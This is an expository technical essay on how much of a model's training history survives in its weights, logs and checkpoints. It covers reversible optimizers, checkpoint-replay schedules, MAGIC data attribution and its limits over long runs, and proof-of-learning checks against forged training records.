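A simple example proves that training can erase information. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on a number x is (w − x)²/2. The gradient on a batch is w minus the batch's average. The batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} have the same average, 3, so they produce the same updates from any starting weight. Even with unlimited time, nobody can tell from the final weight which batch the model trained on.

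Larger networks usually train on averages over batches too. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that datasets with no examples in common can lead to arbitrarily similar weights. So no one can prove from the weights alone that training did not use a particular example.

Finding a suitable replacement for a given batch is much harder than proving that one can exist. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors in updates from known replacement methods with the rounding differences that appear when someone repeats a training step. When the methods replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the rounding differences in two common number formats, and about 100 times as large in the less precise BF16. In a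 fully connected network, a batch may have infinitely many exact replacements if the inputs can be any real numbers, but Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one with valid pixel values and labels may be computationally infeasible.

Dixit (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proves that suitable replacements are rare, so a randomly chosen point is extremely unlikely to work. For a data point of d numbers, the set of points whose gradient matches a given one to within ε shrinks like ε^((d − r)/2), where r is the number of directions in which the gradient hardly changes. If d − r is 100, halving ε makes the set about 2^50 times smaller.

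A counting argument shows that a large language model's weights nevertheless lack most of the information in its training text. Knowing the weights can shorten the description of the text by at most the weights' compressed length. For OPEN-1B, that length is about 18 billion bits, while the description of the text is roughly 1.5 trillion bits long. Unless the text has a much shorter description than anyone has found, nearly 99% of its information is missing from the weights, and no method can recover it from them alone.

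This argument doesn't rule out recovering a fine-tuning dataset, which Morris and colleagues note may take up less than a gigabyte, far less than the weights of a large model. It also doesn't apply to a single training step. One step of OPEN-1B's training used roughly 5 million tokens, which compress to less than 20 million bits, far less than the weights it changed. The weights before and after a step could therefore identify its batch almost uniquely, even though the final weights are compatible with an enormous number of training texts.

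## How much record is needed to run training backwards?

A finished network's weights do not determine most of its training history, partly because every step overwrites the weights before it. Ordinary programs lose their past in the same way. When a program replaces a 7 with a 0, nothing in the new state shows whether the old value was a 7 or a 3. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that any computation can avoid this loss. His machine records the rule it applies at each step on an extra tape, called the history tape. The present state and the latest record together determine the previous state, so the machine can undo its steps one by one.

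The physicist Rolf Landauer had pointed out that such a record only postpones the loss, because someone has to erase the tape before reusing it. Bennett's machine clears the tape without losing information. It computes the output while filling the history tape, copies the output onto a third tape, and then runs the computation backwards. This empties the history tape and turns the original output back into the input, but leaves the copy. For a computation of n steps with an output of l symbols, this takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps, since the reversible machine needs two steps for each original one and runs them both forwards and backwards.

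This is possible because anyone with the input and the machine can produce the same history tape again, so recomputation can replace part of the record. Bennett proposed dividing a long job into segments. After each segment, the machine clears the history tape and keeps only a copy of its working memory, like a checkpoint in training. If the job has n steps and the memory has s squares, the best division needs about 2√(ns) squares of temporary storage. A job of a million steps with 100 squares of memory then needs 20,000 squares instead of a million, but takes twice as long as with a single full-length tape. Bennett expected that nesting segments inside larger segments could reduce the storage to an amount that grows only like log n, with the time growing perhaps like n².

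### Undoing a step of training

The simplest training rule, w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t), is hard to undo even for someone who knows which data the step used, because the gradient g(t) depends on the unknown old weights. Sometimes the old weights can't be recovered at all. For example, with a single weight w, the loss (w − x)²/2 and a learning rate η of 1, the new weight equals x whatever the old one was.

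In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015), Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams used a common variant of gradient descent that is easier to reverse. They wanted to calculate how a network's final performance depends on its training settings, such as 800 separate learning rates in a run of 100 steps. The calculation goes through the steps from last to first, so it needs all the earlier weights in reverse order.

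In their variant, each weight has a velocity v, which is a running average of past updates. A number γ between 0 and 1, the momentum, sets how much of the old velocity remains after each step:

v(t+1) = γ v(t) − (1 − γ) g(t)

w(t+1) = w(t) + η v(t+1)

Someone who has the new weight and the new velocity can go back in three moves:

1. Subtract η v(t+1) from the new weight, which gives the old weight w(t).
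2. Calculate the gradient g(t) at the old weight, using the same batch of data.
3. Calculate the old velocity as v(t) = [v(t+1) + (1 − γ) g(t)] / γ.

Suppose the loss is (w − 3)²/2, the weight is 5, the velocity is 1, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. The gradient is 2, so the new velocity is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and the new weight is 5 + 0.7 = 5.7. The backward step first recovers the old weight, 5.7 − 0.7 = 5. The gradient there is again 2, so the old velocity is (0.7 + 0.1 × 2)/0.9 = 1. Forward and backward steps each need one gradient calculation, so reversing a run takes about as long as the run itself.

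### The bits that rounding destroys

With exact arithmetic, this would work for any number of steps. Maclaurin and colleagues report that it fails completely on a real computer. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, and each multiplication by γ loses some of the last ones. The backward run divides by γ at every step, which enlarges the resulting errors. With γ = 0.9, these divisions alone magnify an error about 38,000 times in 100 steps and more than 10^45 times in 1,000. The backward run ends far from the true starting point, usually with numbers too large for the computer to represent.

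Keeping the full velocity at every step would prevent the loss of information, but training would then never settle, like a ball rolling without friction. Maclaurin and colleagues argue that the problem is fundamental, because training would ideally lead from every starting point to the same best weights, and the starting point could not be recovered from those weights.

They therefore store what the multiplication destroys. The amount follows from a count. If a velocity can take N different values, multiplying by γ squeezes them into a range with room for only about γN. On average 1/γ old values land on each new one, and picking out the right one takes

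log₂(1/γ) bits per weight per step.

This is one bit for γ = 0.5, 0.152 bits for γ = 0.9 and 0.029 bits for γ = 0.98.

To store a fraction of a bit, Maclaurin and colleagues represent velocities as integers and write γ as a ratio such as 9/10. A separate integer, the buffer, collects the lost information. Suppose the velocity is 1,237 and the buffer contains 4:

1. Dividing 1,237 by 10 gives 123 with a remainder of 7. The remainder becomes the buffer's new last digit, which makes the buffer 47.
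2. Multiplying 123 by 9 gives 1,107. The next multiple of 9 is 1,116, so there is room to add any number from 0 to 8 and still recover 123 later.
3. Dividing the buffer by 9 gives 5 with a remainder of 2. The 2 moves into the velocity, which becomes 1,109, and the buffer shrinks to 5.

Running these operations backwards gives 1,237 and 4 again. The new velocity differs slightly from 0.9 × 1,237 = 1,113.3, but the difference is negligible for the 64-bit integers the method uses. The buffer grows tenfold and then shrinks ninefold, so it gains log₂(10/9) = 0.152 bits per step on average, which matches the count. Storing a new 32-bit number at every step would take about 200 times as much space.

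For a network with a billion weights and a run of 10,000 steps, the buffers take up about 190 gigabytes. A 32-bit copy of the weights after every step would take up 40 terabytes.

### What the stored bits add

The 190 gigabytes of buffers can't reverse even one full step without the training data and their order, because each backward step has to calculate the gradient on the same batch as the original step.

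If the data, their order and the settings are available, however, almost everything in the buffers can be recomputed, as with Bennett's history tape. The buffers collect 1,520 bits per weight over 10,000 steps, but the whole run follows from these inputs and the initial weights. The initial weights take up only 64 bits each, or 8 gigabytes in total, and a short seed can usually generate them.

The buffers are useful because they save time. Someone with only the seed and the data can reach any earlier state by training again from the start. But visiting all 10,000 states in reverse order this way, without storing any of them, would take about 50 million steps, because each state requires a restart. With the buffers, it takes 10,000 steps.

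### Reversing Adam

Large language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, not with plain momentum. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, apart from small corrections, and moves the weight in proportion to the result, r. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by a factor of 1 − ηλ:

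w(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) w(t) − η r

Since r depends only on the updated averages, someone who has them can solve this equation for w(t) without any data. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-DTE*, use this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. One group of processors trains the model, while another generates the outputs and regularly needs the new weights. In their tests, fewer than 2% of the 16-bit weights changed from one version to the next, so the system needs to send only those. To find them, it recomputes the previous weights from the equation instead of keeping a copy. Peng and colleagues point out that the equation is exact in algebra but is not guaranteed to recover every bit of the 32-bit weights that the optimizer uses.

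Going back further requires the earlier averages. We can recover them as in the momentum case, by calculating the gradient on the right batch and dividing by each average's decay factor, but rounding errors grow in the same way. Maclaurin and colleagues thought their storage method could presumably extend to Adam. Donaghy and colleagues used decay factors of 0.9 and 0.95 for OPEN-1B, so by the same count the method would have to store 0.152 + 0.074 = 0.226 bits per weight per step, ignoring the negligible loss from shrinking the weights. For 1.61 billion weights and 80,957 steps, this comes to about 3.7 terabytes. The log would also have to list ten updates that the run skipped because of unusually large gradients.

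This estimate assumes that the optimizer uses fixed-point numbers, which are equally spaced. Large training runs use floating-point numbers, whose spacing grows with their size. Maclaurin and colleagues note that floating point still loses information, but in the addition that follows the multiplication by γ rather than in the multiplication itself. Nobody appears to have reversed a large AdamW run in this way.

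### REPLAY: going back by running forward

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, mention both obstacles, numerical precision and the many training rules that have no inverse. Their algorithm, REPLAY, recomputes any state by training forward again from an earlier saved state, rather than undoing steps. This requires training to be deterministic, so they fix the data order and all other randomness. A state includes the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights.

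The simplest version saves every other state and recomputes the ones in between, which halves the storage at the cost of T/2 extra steps for a run of T steps. REPLAY saves far more by arranging the states in a tree:

1. It divides the run into k segments of equal length and trains once, saving only the state at the start of each segment.
2. It goes to the last segment, divides it into k smaller segments, and trains through it again, saving the state at the start of each of these.
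3. It repeats this until the segments are a single step long, so that k consecutive states are in memory.
4. It uses these states in reverse order, deletes them, and moves on to the segment before.

Dividing by k until one step is left takes log_k(T) levels. At most k states are in storage for each level, so the total is at most k log_k(T). Over the whole procedure, each level trains through every part of the run at most once, which adds up to at most T log_k(T) extra steps. For T = 32,768, which is 2^15, 8^5 and 32^3, the choice of k makes a large difference:

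| Method | Levels | Stored states | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 15 | 30 | 15T = 491,520 |
| k = 8 | 5 | 40 | 5T = 163,840 |
| k = 32 | 3 | 96 | 3T = 98,304 |
| Save every state | – | 32,768 | 0 |

Moving from k = 2 to k = 8 takes only ten more stored states and cuts the extra work by two thirds. The bound for k = 2 is loose, though, because REPLAY only has to train through the first half of a segment to reach its midpoint. Each level therefore covers half the run, and the actual work is about 7.5T.

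A better schedule exists for the same storage. Zhang and Constantinescu (2021), in *Optimal Checkpointing for Adjoint Multistage Time-Stepping Schemes*, give a formula that Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther proved for any step-by-step computation. With room for s states, the smallest possible number of recomputed steps is

rT − C(s + r, r − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and r is the smallest whole number for which C(s + r, r) is at least T. For s = 30, C(33, 3) is 5,456, which is too small, and C(34, 4) is 46,376, so r is 4. The minimum is then 4 × 32,768 − 5,984 = 125,088 steps, or about 3.8T. With 96 states it is about 2.9T, so REPLAY with k = 32 is already close to the best possible. The formula assumes that every step takes equally long and that saving and loading a state takes no time, which is optimistic when a state is many gigabytes.

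Maclaurin and colleagues rejected checkpoints because they expected they would need too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps. That is true of a plain list of evenly spaced checkpoints, but not of a tree, whose storage grows only with the logarithm of T. Bennett had already suggested nesting in 1973. He estimated a much longer running time than REPLAY's because his machine has to undo the computation of each saved state, whereas an ordinary computer can delete it.

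The tree can require more storage than the buffers. For a billion weights and 10,000 steps, k = 10 requires up to 40 states. With 32 bits for each weight and each velocity, a state takes up 8 gigabytes, so the total is up to 320 gigabytes, compared with 190 for the buffers. The tree also requires up to 40,000 extra steps, compared with 10,000 for the buffers. But it works with any optimizer and with ordinary floating-point numbers, as long as the run is repeatable. Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to 2 billion weights, in some cases to estimate how individual training examples affect the finished model.

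### A small log and a large archive

The record needed to repeat a training run can be very small. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a log that is used to delete data from a model by replaying training without them. The log has a 32-byte record for each small batch, containing the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and a few checks against errors. A separate list identifies the training examples in order, so the complete log is larger. OPEN-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens in about 24 million small batches, so its 32-byte records would take up less than 800 megabytes.

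Donaghy and colleagues don't need the separate list, because their seed sets the order through three random generators. One chooses the source of the next document, such as web pages or code. The other two shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Unlike with most training software, the order stays the same if the number of processors changes. Python's built-in function for turning names into numbers could have changed the order, because it can give different results each time a program starts, so they used a standard hash instead. The run stopped and restarted six times, and after each restart they compared hashes of the repeated steps with the originals.

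*ReplayAudit* (2026) gives evidence that exact replay also works for fine-tuning larger models. It reports 2,100 steps on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every replayed step matched the original bit for bit. For the two smaller models, deterministic and ordinary training gave accuracies within 0.011 percentage points of each other.

A log of this kind makes every past state computable, but reaching one may take as long as the original run. Checkpoints shorten the wait. In OPEN-1B's case, the weights and both running averages take up about 16 gigabytes per state. The table shows how the longest wait for any single state depends on what the developer keeps, assuming the same 48 processors and leaving out the data:

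| Kept in addition to code, seed and data | Storage | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 28 days |
| A checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 1.3 terabytes | 13 hours |
| A checkpoint every 100 steps (as released) | 13 terabytes | 78 minutes |
| Every state | 1,300 terabytes | Time to read the file |

The earlier measure of hidden history describes the same difference. Let h be the weights after step 40,050. Given the code, seed and data, K(h) is tiny, because a short program can run the training up to that step. With a time limit of one hour, the shortest known description is a compressed copy of about 18 billion bits, so the weights are, as far as anyone knows, present but hidden. Given the checkpoint from step 40,000 as well, a short program can produce the weights in 23 minutes, so they become readable. The checkpoint adds almost no information, since the seed and data already determine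 it.

If a record contains every hundredth state but not the seed and data order, those saved states are available immediately. But nobody can recompute the 99 states between one checkpoint and the next without first finding out which data the network saw at each step.

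## What do training logs let one find out that weights do not?

Someone with a complete log can repeat a training run with or without changes. If they remove some examples and keep everything else the same, the new run shows how this particular network would have differed without those examples.

Even someone with unlimited time may be unable to work out from the final weights what a training example contributed. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway toward a number in the training data. One run trains on 4 and then on 3, which moves the weight to 2 and then to 2.5. Another run trains on 2 and then on 4, which moves it to 1 and then to 2.5. Without the 4, the first run would end at 1.5 and the second at 1, so nobody can tell from the final weight alone whether the 4 added 1 or 1.5.

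Given the log, a short program can retrain the network without some of the training examples to find what difference they made, but this takes about as long as the original run. Each retraining covers only one choice of removed examples, so measuring what each of 50,000 training images contributed would mean training 50,000 networks. Researchers in data attribution look for faster estimates.

### One backward pass for every possible removal

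Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example an importance, which multiplies its loss during training. An importance of 1 is normal, and 0 removes the example. They fix the seed, the data order and all other randomness, so that a measurement of the finished network, such as its loss on one test image, depends only on the importances. The score β_i of example i is the rate at which the measurement changes with that example's importance. If S is a set of removed examples, the prediction is

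measurement without S ≈ measurement with all data − sum over i in S of β_i.

MAGIC calculates the scores by going through the training run backwards:

1. It calculates how the measurement would respond to a small change in the final state of the weights and the optimizer.
2. It loads the state before the last step, along with that step's batch. From these it calculates how a small change in the importance of each example in the batch would have affected the measurement through this step, and adds the result to the example's score.
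3. It calculates how the measurement would respond to a small change in the state before this step, then does the same for the step before.

The REPLAY algorithm from the previous section supplies the earlier states in reverse order. MAGIC therefore needs the data, their order, the settings and a way to reconstruct every state.

In the one-weight model, the scores give the exact effect of removing either number, but not of removing both. In the run that trains on 4 and then 3, the measurement is the final weight, 2.5. The 3 moved the weight by 0.5 in the last step, so its score is 0.5. The 4 moved it by 2, and the last step halved that difference, so its score is 1. Subtracting either score from 2.5 gives the final weight of a run without that number. Subtracting both gives 1, but a run without any data would stay at 0. The scores leave out the interaction between the two numbers: how far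 the 3 moves the weight depends on whether the 4 came first.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the importances must not change the scores much. Many standard training programs don't meet this condition. The Adam optimizer, for example, takes the square root of a running average, and the slope of the square root grows without limit as the average approaches zero, so Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant under the root. One can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data used in those steps receive no scores.

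### How well do the predictions match retraining?

Ilyas and Engstrom retrained the network many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training examples, and measured its loss on a set of test examples. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses across the retrained networks, averaged over the test examples. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

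Their first network was an image classifier trained for 600 steps on 50,000 small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset. MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The second was Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers by training a small set of additional weights. MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than random guessing. The scores fell when the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%, as expected of a method that ignores interactions.

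The existing methods had more to work with than the final weights:

| Method | What it uses | How it estimates the effect of an example |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | The training data and the weights from one or more checkpoints or trained models | Compares compressed gradients of training and test examples, treating the network as linear around its final weights |
| EK-FAC | The training data and the final weights | Compares gradients, corrected by an estimate of how the loss curves around the final weights |
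| MAGIC | The training data, their order, the settings and every state of the run | Follows the effect through each recorded step |

The comparison therefore shows how much following the run's actual steps helps someone who already has the data. It also favors MAGIC in one respect, because it keeps the seed and data order of a single run, while earlier methods were meant to predict the average behavior of networks trained from new random seeds. A method could predict that average perfectly and still be wrong about one network.

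MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each prediction it explains, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the computation that TRAK and EK-FAC need hardly grows with the number of predictions, so they need less than MAGIC for large test sets.

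### Attribution over a long run

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on two language models trained from scratch, which takes far more than 600 steps. The models had 86 million and 152 million weights. Half of the training text came from the web and half was arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiply first and then add, but none that add first and then multiply. They used MAGIC to estimate how each block of 512 training tokens affected the loss on these missing problems, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

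MAGIC broke down over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps. The sensitivity it passes from each step to the one before grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of between 10^53 and 10^66 over the whole run. A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 10^38, so 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score.

Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the sensitivity during the backward pass but did not change the training. This gave every block a finite score, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each value comes from 12 retrained models and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the true correlation could be zero or moderately high. The scores computed this way are also no longer the exact rates of change that MAGIC is meant to calculate.

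Shorter runs gave much better results. The researchers took four checkpoints of the larger model, continued training from each for 100 steps on new text, and calculated scores for those steps only. They checked each set of scores against 48 retrained models:

| Stage at the checkpoint | Problems solved, out of 200 | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appears | 0 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.86 |
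| Skill forming | 89 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.99 |

These continuations used batches eight times as large as those in the original run. They show that MAGIC works over 100 steps from a real checkpoint, but they don't show which blocks mattered in the original run's steps after that checkpoint.

Longer continuations of the smaller model were less predictable. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. The number of steps can't be the only factor, since the CIFAR-10 classifier reached an LDS of 0.96 over 600 steps. The constant under Adam's square root also matters. With no constant, the scores were not finite. With a constant of 10^-6, the LDS was 0.96, but with 10^-4 the model no longer learned arithmetic.

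A simpler method used the data and the checkpoint at the start of each continuation, but not the steps that followed. It scored each block by how closely the block's gradient matched the gradient of the test loss. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same removals. It rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. Those ratings look plausible, so the error became clear only after retraining. More elaborate checkpoint methods might do better, but the researchers didn't have enough compute to run them.

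### Why a complete log can leave a question hard

The full log contains everything needed to find the effect of removing any blocks, by retraining without them. Estimating that effect without retraining fails over a long training run.

A formula that Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, use as their starting point shows how distance causes trouble. It estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example had been absent from one step of plain gradient descent:

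η × g(test) × [product over all later steps t of (1 − ηH_t)] × g(example).

Here η is the learning rate, g(test) is the gradient of the test loss at the end of training, g(example) is the gradient of the loss on the removed example when the network trained on it, and H_t measures how the loss curves at step t. With many weights, H_t is a matrix and the 1 stands for the identity matrix. In the one-weight model, η is 0.5 and H_t is 1, so each later step halves the difference that an example made. If the loss curves downward in some direction, H_t is negative there and the factor 1 − ηH_t is greater than 1, so the difference grows.

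At a growth rate of 0.45% per step, a tiny difference doubles about every 150 steps. Over 100 steps it grows by a factor of only about 1.6, so an estimate based on infinitely small changes can still be accurate. Over 30,000 steps the predicted effect is impossibly large. The real effect of removing a block must have stopped being proportional to the predicted one long before that, and from then on the scores are of little use for predicting the result of retraining.

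Replaying the recorded log accounts for the batches, their order and the learning rates, but existing methods also assumed plain gradient descent, even for networks trained with AdamW. To isolate the resulting error, Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining. For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text at a learning rate of 10^-5, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84. For a Llama model with a billion weights, it raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at a learning rate of 5 × 10^-7, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at a rate 12 times as high.

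The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. In small image networks, the AdamW version ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, at every learning rate tested. For these networks, each score's error could also be estimated without retraining, and the rank correlation between estimated and true errors across examples was 0.83 to 0.89. Users could use these estimates to identify which scores to distrust. The analysis does not cover MAGIC, which follows the actual optimizer but also relies on infinitely small changes.

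### Facts about one run and facts about the data

The scores of individual blocks are specific to one training run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs that differed only in batch size, optimizer or the constant under the square root in Adam, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from runs with different seeds agreed no better. A developer who loses the log and trains a similar network to get a new one will therefore learn almost nothing about which blocks mattered in the old run.

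Broader patterns did carry over. In the continuations during which the model learned the skill, worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts appeared roughly two to three times as often as expected among the 5% most helpful blocks. They were about as common among the 5% most harmful blocks, so a high share shows that a type of text strongly affects the loss, not that it helps overall.

To measure the overall benefit, the researchers deleted whole types of text and trained the larger model for eight passes through the rest. Without worked examples, it solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks instead. Without the isolated facts, it solved 126. One may therefore be able to find out which kinds of text a skill depends on from new runs on the same data, without the original log.

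### Explaining many predictions at once

To explain 500 predictions of the same network, MAGIC would need 500 backward passes, or as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining predictions. A pass that starts from the loss on image A plus twice the loss on image B returns A's scores plus twice B's. The method estimates each prediction's scores from a limited number of such combinations. It also needs one extra forward pass per combination to find out how much of each combination belongs to each prediction.

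They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories. This table gives the LDS for 500 predictions and removals of 1% of the data:

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Choosing better combinations would not help much. Chen and colleagues also calculated near-ideal combinations from the full set of scores, which nobody would have in practice, and 50 of these reached correlations of only 0.39 and 0.46 with the exact scores. If the 500 sets of scores were equally large and had nothing in common, 50 combinations would capture a tenth of each set's squared size, giving a correlation of √0.1, or about 0.32. The measured correlations are not far above that, so training examples apparently affect different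 predictions in largely separate ways, and knowing their effects on one prediction reveals little about their effects on another.

Retraining once without some of the training data shows how that removal affects every prediction, whereas one backward pass estimates how every possible removal would affect one prediction. Retraining is therefore the better way for a developer to find out what a disputed book contributed to a model, if they can afford it.

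### Checking whether a recorded run took place

All these methods assume that the log is true. In a dispute over who owns a network, for example, a developer may have to prove that they trained it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a record that lets someone else check this claim without repeating the whole run. The developer saves the weights every k steps and notes which examples were in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. They then encrypt, sign and publish the record with a date.

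The verifier first runs a statistical test to see whether the earliest recorded weights look like random initial weights. A small image network failed this test after about seven training steps, so it is hard to pass off a partly trained network as an untrained one. The verifier then finds the Q largest changes between successive checkpoints in each pass through the data. For each change, they load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the k recorded steps, and check whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues check the largest changes because falsely joining two unrelated records would create an unusually large jump.

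If training makes E passes through the data and one step costs C, the check costs about

E · Q · k · C.

The training itself costs E · S · C, where S is the number of steps per pass, so the check takes a fraction Qk/S of the original work. In the researchers' own experiments, E was 200 and S was 390, for a total of 78,000 steps. With Q = 1, the spacing of the checkpoints has these effects:

| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints to store | Steps to repeat | Share of the training |
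|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 2,000 | 2.6% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 7,800 | 10% |
| 390 | 200 | 78,000 | 100% |

Saving one checkpoint per pass through the training data is common practice and adds no storage. But the smallest possible check then reruns a whole pass, so checking every pass means repeating the entire training run.

The verifier has to allow for rounding differences, which grow over a long run much as the effects of removed data can. When Jia and colleagues repeated a single step, the two results differed by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained networks. When they repeated the full CIFAR-10 run with the same initial weights and batches, the difference was 96% of that distance. Standard software settings that reduce randomness lowered this to 57%, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. Jia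 and colleagues concluded that nobody could reproduce an entire run and that the check has to use short segments.

Exactly repeatable training has since removed this obstacle for some models. The released checkpoints of OPEN-1B divide its run into about 800 segments of 100 steps, and a verifier can rerun a segment and require every bit to match. Rerunning ten segments takes about 13 hours on the original number of processors. If a tenth of the segments were false, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment were false, the chance would be about 1%.

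A record is useful as evidence only if it is hard to forge. Jia and colleagues conjectured that working backwards from the final weights to a valid record always takes at least as much computation as training, since every backward step requires at least one gradient calculation. Later work found that a forged record can pass their check and still take less computation than the training it supposedly documents. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that all the protocols up to then relied on rules of thumb, without a proof of security. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), lists both proof-of-learning and attributing a model's behavior to its data as open problems.

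Shavit considers a harder case, in which a government wants to verify that a developer followed rules about large training runs. An accurate log would show how much computation and what kinds of data the run used. But the developer can base a false log on the true one, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training itself.

Shavit suggests having the processors themselves occasionally save part of the weights during training, and having the developer commit to the data and settings at the start of the run. The processors could log a hash of this commitment to prove that it came before the saved weights. Nobody knows at the start what weights the run will produce, so the developer can't choose false data to match them. It is not clear how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its training data during the run, so the developer can't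 commit to all the data at the start.
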